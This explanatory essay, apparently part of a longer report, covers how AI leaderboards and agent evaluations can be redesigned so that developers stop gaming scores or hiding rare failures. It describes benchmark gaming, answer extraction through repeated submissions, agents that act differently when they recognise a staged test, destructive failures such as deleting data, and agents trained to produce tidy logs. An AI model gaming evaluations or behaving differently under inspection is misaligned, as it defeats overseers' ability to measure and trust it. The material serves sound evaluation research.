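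An organiser that saw nearly everyone fail would be tempted to lower the pass mark. Developers who expected this would have a reason to fail together, like the banks that count on a rescue in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. A safer adjustment would be to run one older model on every version of the test and move the pass mark by the change in that model's score. This would correct for harder questions without lowering the mark for a flaw that only the new models share.

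### Votes multiplied by value

Donahue and Raghavan propose to keep users' choices but to count how good the chosen answers are. Their *weighted win rate* for a model on a task is

p · v

where p is the probability that users choose the model and v is the value of its answer. It resembles a shop's revenue, which is its share of customers multiplied by what each one pays.

In the earlier example, a newcomer with 12 quality points faces a model that scores 5 at both coding and writing. If the newcomer puts 6 points into each task, it wins 73% of the time at both, and its weighted win rate is 0.73 × 6 = 4.4. If it puts all 12 into coding, it wins almost every coding task and almost no writing task, so its weighted win rate is about (12 + 0)/2 = 6. The weighted win rate therefore favours the specialist, which serves users better, while an ordinary win rate favours the all-rounder.

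Donahue and Raghavan prove that a newcomer ranked by weighted win rate always does best to put all its points into one task. They also prove that users are strictly better off with the weighted leaderboard whenever the newcomer's budget is large enough for their theorem on equal win rates to apply. Both proofs assume that the newcomer can move points freely between tasks and that existing models don't change in response.

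The newcomer may still choose the wrong speciality. Suppose one rival offers quality 5 at coding, and ten rivals each offer quality 4 at writing. A newcomer with 12 points is slightly more likely to win at coding, where there is less competition, so it chooses coding. Users would gain about 7 points per coding task, but would have gained about 8 per writing task. The loss cannot exceed the difference between the quality users already receive on the two tasks, which is 1 here.

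When developers make small improvements to two existing models, a weighted win rate isn't guaranteed to serve users at least as well as an ordinary one. Donahue and Raghavan give an example in which a model scoring 74.3 and 16.45 on two tasks competes with one scoring 70.4 and 14.34. The ordinary win rate leads both developers to work on the second task, and users gain 1 point for each point of improvement by both developers. The weighted version leads them to work on different tasks, and users gain only 0.96. They prove that this can happen only if one developer's improvements on either task would leave users worse off. Improvements can have this effect because users mistakenly choose a weak model more often as it gets closer to a strong one. Among the pairs of real models they tested on a 13-task benchmark, the weighted version never did worse than the ordinary one.

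Reliable values for v are hard to get. Leaderboards rely on votes partly because people are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them. Donahue and Raghavan suggest ratings from one to five stars or one to ten, but accept that these may be noisy or expensive, and that quality can vary within a task. A score of zero must also mean that an answer is worthless. If polite users added 10 points to every score, the all-rounder's weighted win rate would be 11.7 and the specialist's 11.0, so the all-rounder would again earn the higher reward.

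If users rated answers right after reading them, even accurate ratings would not reflect a hidden disaster. The model also assumes that no answer has negative value, which is false for an agent that can destroy data.

### Paying for what the group lacks

The American hedge fund Numerai runs a forecasting tournament in which entrants predict share returns and stake the fund's cryptocurrency on their predictions. Numerai combines the predictions into one, giving more weight to those with larger stakes, and trades on the result. It has paid entrants partly for their own accuracy and partly for what they add to the combined prediction.

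To measure the addition, Numerai removes the part of an entrant's predictions that the combined prediction already contains, then checks how well the remainder matches the outcome. If all the numbers are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this amounts to

added value = r_py − r_pm · r_my

where r_py is the correlation between the entrant's predictions and the outcome, r_pm the correlation between the entrant's predictions and the combination, and r_my the correlation between the combination and the outcome. Suppose r_my is 0.03, a realistic size for share returns. An entrant who is equally accurate but has a correlation of 0.95 with the combination adds 0.0015. A less accurate entrant, with a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome and 0.2 with the combination, adds 0.014, about nine times as much. An exact copy of the combination adds nothing.

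This reverses the incentive to herd, but it needs an outcome that everyone eventually learns, a sensible way to combine answers, and a lot of data. Even with 5,000 independent outcomes, the second entrant's score would have a standard error of about 0.014, as large as the score itself.

An evaluator could reward a new AI model for solving tasks that every existing model fails. A new model that solved the 17 maths problems that every model in Chen's study failed would earn a reward, while a copy of the best model would earn nothing. But if two new models both solved them, neither would add anything to a group that already contained the other. One solution is the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule, which would give each new model half the credit by averaging its contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Rewarding added value can reward a developer for avoiding a shared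 flaw only if the test includes a task that triggers the flaw.

### A lottery for honest forecasts

Forecasters who compete for one prize have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two forecasters think an event has a 70% chance of happening. If one says 70% and the other says 71%, the second is closer to the truth whenever the event happens, so they expect to win 70% of the time. Each therefore wants to report a slightly higher probability than the other.

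Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, remove this incentive by choosing the winner with a weighted lottery. Each forecaster i receives a score R_i between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (y − x)², where y is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. With n forecasters, the chance that i wins is

1/n + (1/n) · (R_i − the average score of the others).

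If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 80% and 60% and it happens, they score 0.96 and 0.84, so their chances of winning are 56% and 44%.

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it does best by maximising its own expected score. If it believes an event has probability q and reports y, its expected score is 1 − q(1 − y)² − (1 − q)y², which is highest when y equals q. Its chance of winning rises only in proportion to any gain in score, so the gamble that helps in an ordinary contest brings no advantage.

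With many events, the organiser holds a lottery for each one and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest forecasts remain the best strategy if the events are independent, but they aren't independent when a common cause affects many of them, which is when correlated tail risk matters most. The lotteries that encourage honesty also make the choice of winner noisier. If one forecaster averages 0.90 and the other 0.85, the better one wins about 69% of contests with 100 events, and about 95% with 1,100 events.

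The same lottery could choose between AI agents if an evaluator scaled their results to lie between 0 and 1. For the risky agent and one careful rival, the scale would have to cover results from −5,000 to 1, so the difference between their ordinary results would almost disappear. On a 300-task test, the careful agent would win about 51% of the time, compared with 26% in an ordinary ranking. The lottery removes the reward for hiding the disaster, but the evaluator would need about 2.8 million tasks to pick the careful agent 95% of the time.

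### Payment dates that depend on the record

If no test can be that long, an alternative is to delay the reward until there is evidence from real use. A fixed delay, like a clawback, may expire before the loss appears. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin propose a delay that changes with performance.

In their model, investors judge a fund manager's skill from past returns and move their money accordingly. The manager can secretly add any gamble that earns nothing on average. Suppose a manager with an average reputation earns $1 million a year, a star earns $3 million and a discredited manager earns nothing. A gamble with equal odds of making the average manager a star or discrediting them is worth $1.5 million on average, so they take it. In a simplified version of the model, the best gamble is to sell insurance against disaster and add noise to the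 premiums so investors can't recognise them.

Makarov and Plantin find that the temptation to gamble is strongest when skilled managers can earn a high return for the risk they take, when a good reputation brings in much more money to manage, and when managers are impatient. Managers who showed early promise and then disappointed are especially likely to gamble. A common hedge fund contract, which pays a fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak, generally doesn't solve the problem once investors can add or withdraw money.

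Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that they prove can eliminate the incentive to gamble. It defers payment to dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance, because skill is easier to tell from luck over a long record. The promised payment also changes over time so that it is always worth at least as much as the manager could earn elsewhere, and the manager has no reason to renegotiate after a lucky run.

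This is consistent with Foster and Young's proof that no payment scheme based on past returns can keep out unskilled managers, because the two models differ in what managers know. Foster and Young include con artists who know they have no skill, while Makarov and Plantin's managers learn about their own skill from the same returns as investors. The contract is therefore better suited to a developer that is unsure how good its agent is than to one that is hiding a known flaw.

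*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, 2014) describes the best date for a bonus as a balance between the information gained by waiting and the cost of the employee's impatience. Competition for staff can upset this balance. John Thanassoulis found that when banks compete hard enough for bankers, the best contracts allow some risk-shifting because preventing it costs too much. AI developers competing for a small number of researchers may face the same pressure.

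### Who could make AI developers wait?

A leaderboard could withhold a model's official rank until the model had a record of safe use, much as Arena already treats some new scores as provisional. But the developer could win customers immediately by publishing its own results. Boards or regulators could defer staff bonuses, although shareholders can undo some pay rules by changing other parts of a contract. The legal scholar James Spindler argues that deferral does little to change behaviour unless it is long compared with an executive's time in the job. An AI model may go out of use before a three-year deferral ends.

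Large customers are in the best position to impose something similar, because they control the payment. A company could hold back part of an agent's price until the agent had completed a set number of tasks without a serious failure. If the company required the 150,000 clean tasks needed to clear the risky agent, an agent that handled 1,000 tasks a day would finish in five months, but one that handled 100 a day would need about four years. A developer that discounts future income at 20% a year would value a payment four years away at less than half its face value. The count would also have to restart after a major update, because the old version's record provides little evidence about new flaws.

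If every developer failed on the same day, each would keep its place in the ranking but lose the withheld money. Failing together would therefore not protect a developer unless its customers decided to excuse everyone.

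## Changing what the test measures

A leaderboard's organiser usually can't decide how much a high rank is worth, but it can change the test. Each remedy in the table is aimed at a different weakness, and the evidence for them ranges from mathematical proof to suggestion.

| Change to the test | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every model for the test first | Special preparation for one test | Proofs, and tests on open models | Training every model, with its developer's permission |
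| Draw tasks at random from a hidden set | Neglect of abilities missing from public tests | Proofs and a simulation | Noisier scores that outsiders can't check |
| Limit variants and publish all their scores | Publishing only the luckiest score | Proposal | Less freedom to experiment in private |
| Show only clear improvements | Learning the answers from repeated scores | Proofs, simulated attacks and one replayed contest | Very large tests or coarse scores |
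| Require success on every repeated attempt | Erratic performance | Already in use in tests of agents | Several times as much computing |
| Average the worst few per cent of results | Rare, severe losses | Proposal for leaderboards | Putting a figure on every kind of damage |
| Stage emergencies and inspect agents' actions | Rare failures and unsafe habits | Already in use in some tests of agents | Expert time and access to records |
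| Report which failures models share | Failures that coincide | Proposal | One large test that every model takes |

None of this evidence measures whether developers respond by taking less tail risk.

### Equal preparation

A developer's model can outrank a better one if the developer trains it specifically for the test. *Equal tuning*, also known as tune-before-test, reduces this advantage. The evaluator gives every model the same training for the test before scoring it, so the developer's own test training adds little to the score.

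Chen and colleagues add this step to their leaderboard game. The organiser announces how much training every model will receive, and developers then decide whether to add more of their own. As in the original game, the only stable outcome is a correct ranking with no extra effort. It exists if, for every place r below first,

c(e_r(Δ)) ≥ R_{r−1} − R_r

where Δ is the amount of equal tuning, e_r(Δ) is the extra effort that the model in place r needs to overtake the one above it, c is the cost of that effort, and R_r is the reward for place r.

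Giving every model more of the same tuning before the test never lowers the cost of overtaking another model. The proof keeps the game's earlier assumptions about how training raises scores. It also assumes that a better model scores higher after the same training, and that each extra unit of training costs at least as much as the one before.

If equal tuning raised the cost of a point from $1 million to $5 million and left the 2-point gap unchanged, the weaker model's developer in the earlier contest would have to spend $10 million to close the gap. The prize was also $10 million, so the developer would gain nothing by overtaking.

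In the case study with Qwen2.5, changing the order of two models took 18 steps of extra training before equal tuning. After 3,000 steps of equal tuning, it would take at least 384,668 steps, or about 3 million practice examples. Chen and colleagues extrapolated this figure from curves fitted to much shorter training runs, so it is very uncertain. But even if it were a hundred times too high, changing the order would still take over 200 times as much extra training as it did before the tuning.

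Much less tuning might be enough. For the pair of models that was hardest to keep in order, Chen and colleagues estimate that 4 steps of tuning would deter a developer for whom a higher place was worth 1,000 steps. The stronger model in that pair learned about three times as fast as the weaker one. If both had learned equally fast, the same formula would give 73 steps. Leading models from rival companies may be closer in learning speed than large and small versions of one model are.

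*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested equal tuning on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal tuning raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed fell from about 24% to 12%.

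Rankings can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all favour models that learn quickly from a little practice. But the tuned rankings also agreed better with how well the models predicted text written after their release, with τ rising from 0.48 to 0.74. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard already ranks models after tuning them.

The study required 1,464 tuned models. Many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies don't easily let outsiders tune their models. The choice of tuning data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources and found that its accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% depending on the source.

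One proposal is to train each model on one solved example and then on the test's questions, without the answers, by rewarding whatever answer the model gives most often. Changing the solved example moved the score by less than 1%. But rewarding the most frequent answer could reinforce a mistake that a model makes consistently.

Equal tuning measures what a model could do after training, but most customers use the model as released. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour therefore still has to test the released version.

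### Hidden tasks

Equal tuning gives developers no reason to work on abilities that the test leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), propose that the evaluator announce how it will draw and score tasks, but keep the set of tasks and the draw secret until the developer has chosen its model.

Suppose five abilities matter equally and a developer knows about all five, but the evaluator can test only three. If the evaluator publishes its tasks, a developer who cares only about the score will work on those three abilities. If the evaluator keeps the tasks hidden and the developer thinks any of the five abilities might come up, the developer's best strategy is to work on all five, which also improves performance on the two that the evaluator can't test.

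This depends on what the developer believes. If it correctly guesses the three abilities, it will ignore the other two. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator draws a single task, the average performance users lose is at most

4B · D

where B is the most by which one model can outscore another on any task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs are from what matters to users. It is half the sum of the differences between the probability the developer gives each task and that task's importance. In the example, D is 0 if the developer expects all five abilities equally and 0.4 if it expects only the three. Since the loss can never exceed B, the guarantee is useful only when D is below 0.25.

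Each round of testing also shows the developer some of the tasks. Drawing eight tasks instead of one cuts the standard error of a score by almost two thirds, but reveals eight times as many tasks. To stay ahead of the developer, the evaluator has to keep using incident reports and audits to find and fill gaps in its test.

Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on a real benchmark. The tasks drew on eight skills, four of which the evaluator knew at the start. When the evaluator never updated its test, the developer specialised more and more in what the test measured. When the evaluator did update it, specialisation rose at first and then declined. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly. The simulated developer always responded optimally, which real developers may not do.

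Hidden tests are harder for outsiders to audit, and adding new tasks takes work. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM leaderboard added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### Repeated submissions

Limiting how many private variants a developer can test reduces the gain from publishing only the luckiest score. With 1,000 votes each, the best of three identical copies on Arena gains about 9 points from luck, compared with 22 for the best of 27. Singh and colleagues suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but a developer could get around it by testing nine batches of three. Publishing every score solves this problem, because readers can see how many attempts the developer made. However, rivals also see the failed experiments, so developers may run fewer experiments.

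These rules don't stop a developer from training on leaked test tasks, though ranking by average win rate makes that more work. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under this rule, finding the set of tasks that takes the least work to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a developer may easily find a good enough set for a particular leaderboard.

If a test has fixed answers, its scores can reveal them. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The contestant flips every answer on each list that scores below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. After the flips, the lists average only about 51.3%, but the majority answers score about 79%. On new questions, the contestant would still score 50%.

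*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that resists this attack. It shows each contestant's best score and changes it only when a new submission beats it by a set margin. With a margin of 1 point and a displayed score of 70, a submission that scores 70.6 leaves the display at 70, while one that scores 71.4 raises it to 71 after rounding. A contestant's displayed score can therefore rise only about 100 times, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

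In their simulated attack on a 4,000-question test, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly while the Ladder's stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as the original. Few contestants there had over-tuned their entries, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competition but doesn't show that it stops real cheating.

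Both experiments used a version that sets its own margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows that a contestant can defeat this version by swapping one "yes" and one "no" at a time. A fixed margin is safer but needs a large test. Zheng estimates that scores accurate to 10 percentage points need about 1,000 questions, and that accuracy to 1 point needs about a million. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the error rate by adding randomness, which would reduce the million to roughly 100,000, ignoring constant factors, but many leading models would still appear tied.

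A contestant can also weaken the protection by using several accounts, and can escape it entirely by opening a new one for every submission. An organiser therefore has to treat all of a developer's variants as one contestant. The Ladder is of little use on Arena, where visitors ask new questions and there is no fixed list of answers to discover.

### Every attempt, and the worst ones

Most leaderboards report average success, which doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If an agent must complete a task eight times in a row to get credit for it, the first agent scores 43% (0.9⁸) and the second still scores 90%.

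*Bank-World* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the ranking of the three models depended heavily on the measure.

| Model | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 25 tasks, but a larger test found similar gaps. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate and second by this stricter measure.

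An evaluator can also estimate success over fewer attempts than it ran. If an agent succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no failure is

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds seven times out of eight scores 75% for two attempts and zero for eight. *Bank-World* cautions that the result predicts future attempts only if they are independent and nothing about the task or the agent's set-up changes.

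Ranking agents this way would discourage erratic performance but do little to prevent hidden disasters. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still pass eight in a row 99.2% of the time. Like any pass-or-fail score, the measure also doesn't reflect how bad a failure is.

An evaluator could account for severity by reporting the average result in the worst 1% of cases, called *expected shortfall* in finance. The risky agent from the earlier example, which loses 5,000 points on one task in 1,000, loses about 499 points on average in its worst 1% of tasks, while the careful agent earns 0.9. Value at risk would not reveal this danger because it is only the result at the boundary of the worst 1%, where the risky agent still earns 1 point.

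Expected shortfall can also show a risk that the overall average doesn't. If the rare failure meant a loss of only 50 points, the risky agent would have the better overall average but would lose an average of about 4 points per task in its worst 1% of tasks. A customer who couldn't tolerate such losses might prefer the careful agent.

But the measure can't include a disaster that never occurred in the test. The risky agent gets through most 300-task tests without one, and in those tests even its worst three results are better than the careful agent's. The evaluator also has to decide how many points to deduct for a leaked medical record or a deleted database.

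### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a customer wants 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure (the exact figure is 29,956). An evaluator that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials.

Writing 30,000 different tasks is much harder than running them. If each trial took ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent could finish all 30,000 in about two days. Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for writing more. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tasks 100 times each, and failures on the same task have a correlation of 0.1. By the variance formula for correlated errors, the 30,000 trials provide only as much information as about 2,750 independent ones. If the agent passed every trial, the results would support an upper limit on its failure rate of roughly 1 in 900.

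Stress tests need far fewer trials when the evaluator knows what might trigger a failure. Suppose a disk is almost full in one task in 1,000, and an agent destroys data in one in ten of those tasks but never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but an evaluator who fills the disk on purpose has a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 29 trials. A clean result gives no information about other triggers, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a staged emergency. Researchers at Princeton University recommend generating variations automatically, for example by renaming fields, reordering responses and introducing faults.

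Inspecting an agent's actions can reveal a dangerous habit before it causes any damage. Suppose an agent deletes files without making a copy in one task in 20, and a copy turns out to be needed in one of every 50 such cases. The habit then causes damage in one task in 1,000, so a 300-task test has only a 26% chance of showing the damage. But an evaluator who reads the logs has a 95% chance of seeing the habit within 59 tasks. Hedge fund investors need to see a manager's positions for the same reason.

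Inspection can also correct unfair scores. When the Princeton researchers audited their own test, they found that agents failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. File names also revealed which benchmark the agents were taking. Such audits take time from skilled people, and developers may not want to share full logs. If evaluators rewarded tidy logs, developers might train agents to produce them without changing the risky behaviour.

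### Reporting shared failures

The measures described so far assess each model separately, so they can't show whether models fail on the same tasks. Evidence on correlated errors suggests that leaderboards should publish this overlap too. The table shows an invented case in which five established models all fail the same 50 of 1,000 tasks, and two new models are just as accurate as those five.

| | Model X | Model Y |
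|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks failed | 100 | 100 |
| Failed tasks that all five established models also fail | 45 | 10 |
| Tasks that only the new model solves | 5 | 40 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank X and Y equally, but a customer who already uses the other five models would gain much more from Y, which solves 40 of the 50 tasks that all five fail. The report should count these joint failures directly, because correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail the same task.

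Experts should check the 50 tasks by hand, since a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. A reward for low overlap could encourage erratic behaviour, because a model that fails at random shares fewer failures with its rivals than one that always fails on the same hard tasks. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running each task several times and counting it as failed only when the model fails most attempts.

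Every model would have to take the same test, and publishing results for each question would help developers tune their models to the test. The organiser could instead keep the questions secret and publish only the counts. For rare disasters, the main difficulty is still the sample size. To show with 95% confidence that all the models fail together less than once in 10,000 tasks, every model would have to attempt the same set of about 30,000 independent tasks without a joint failure.
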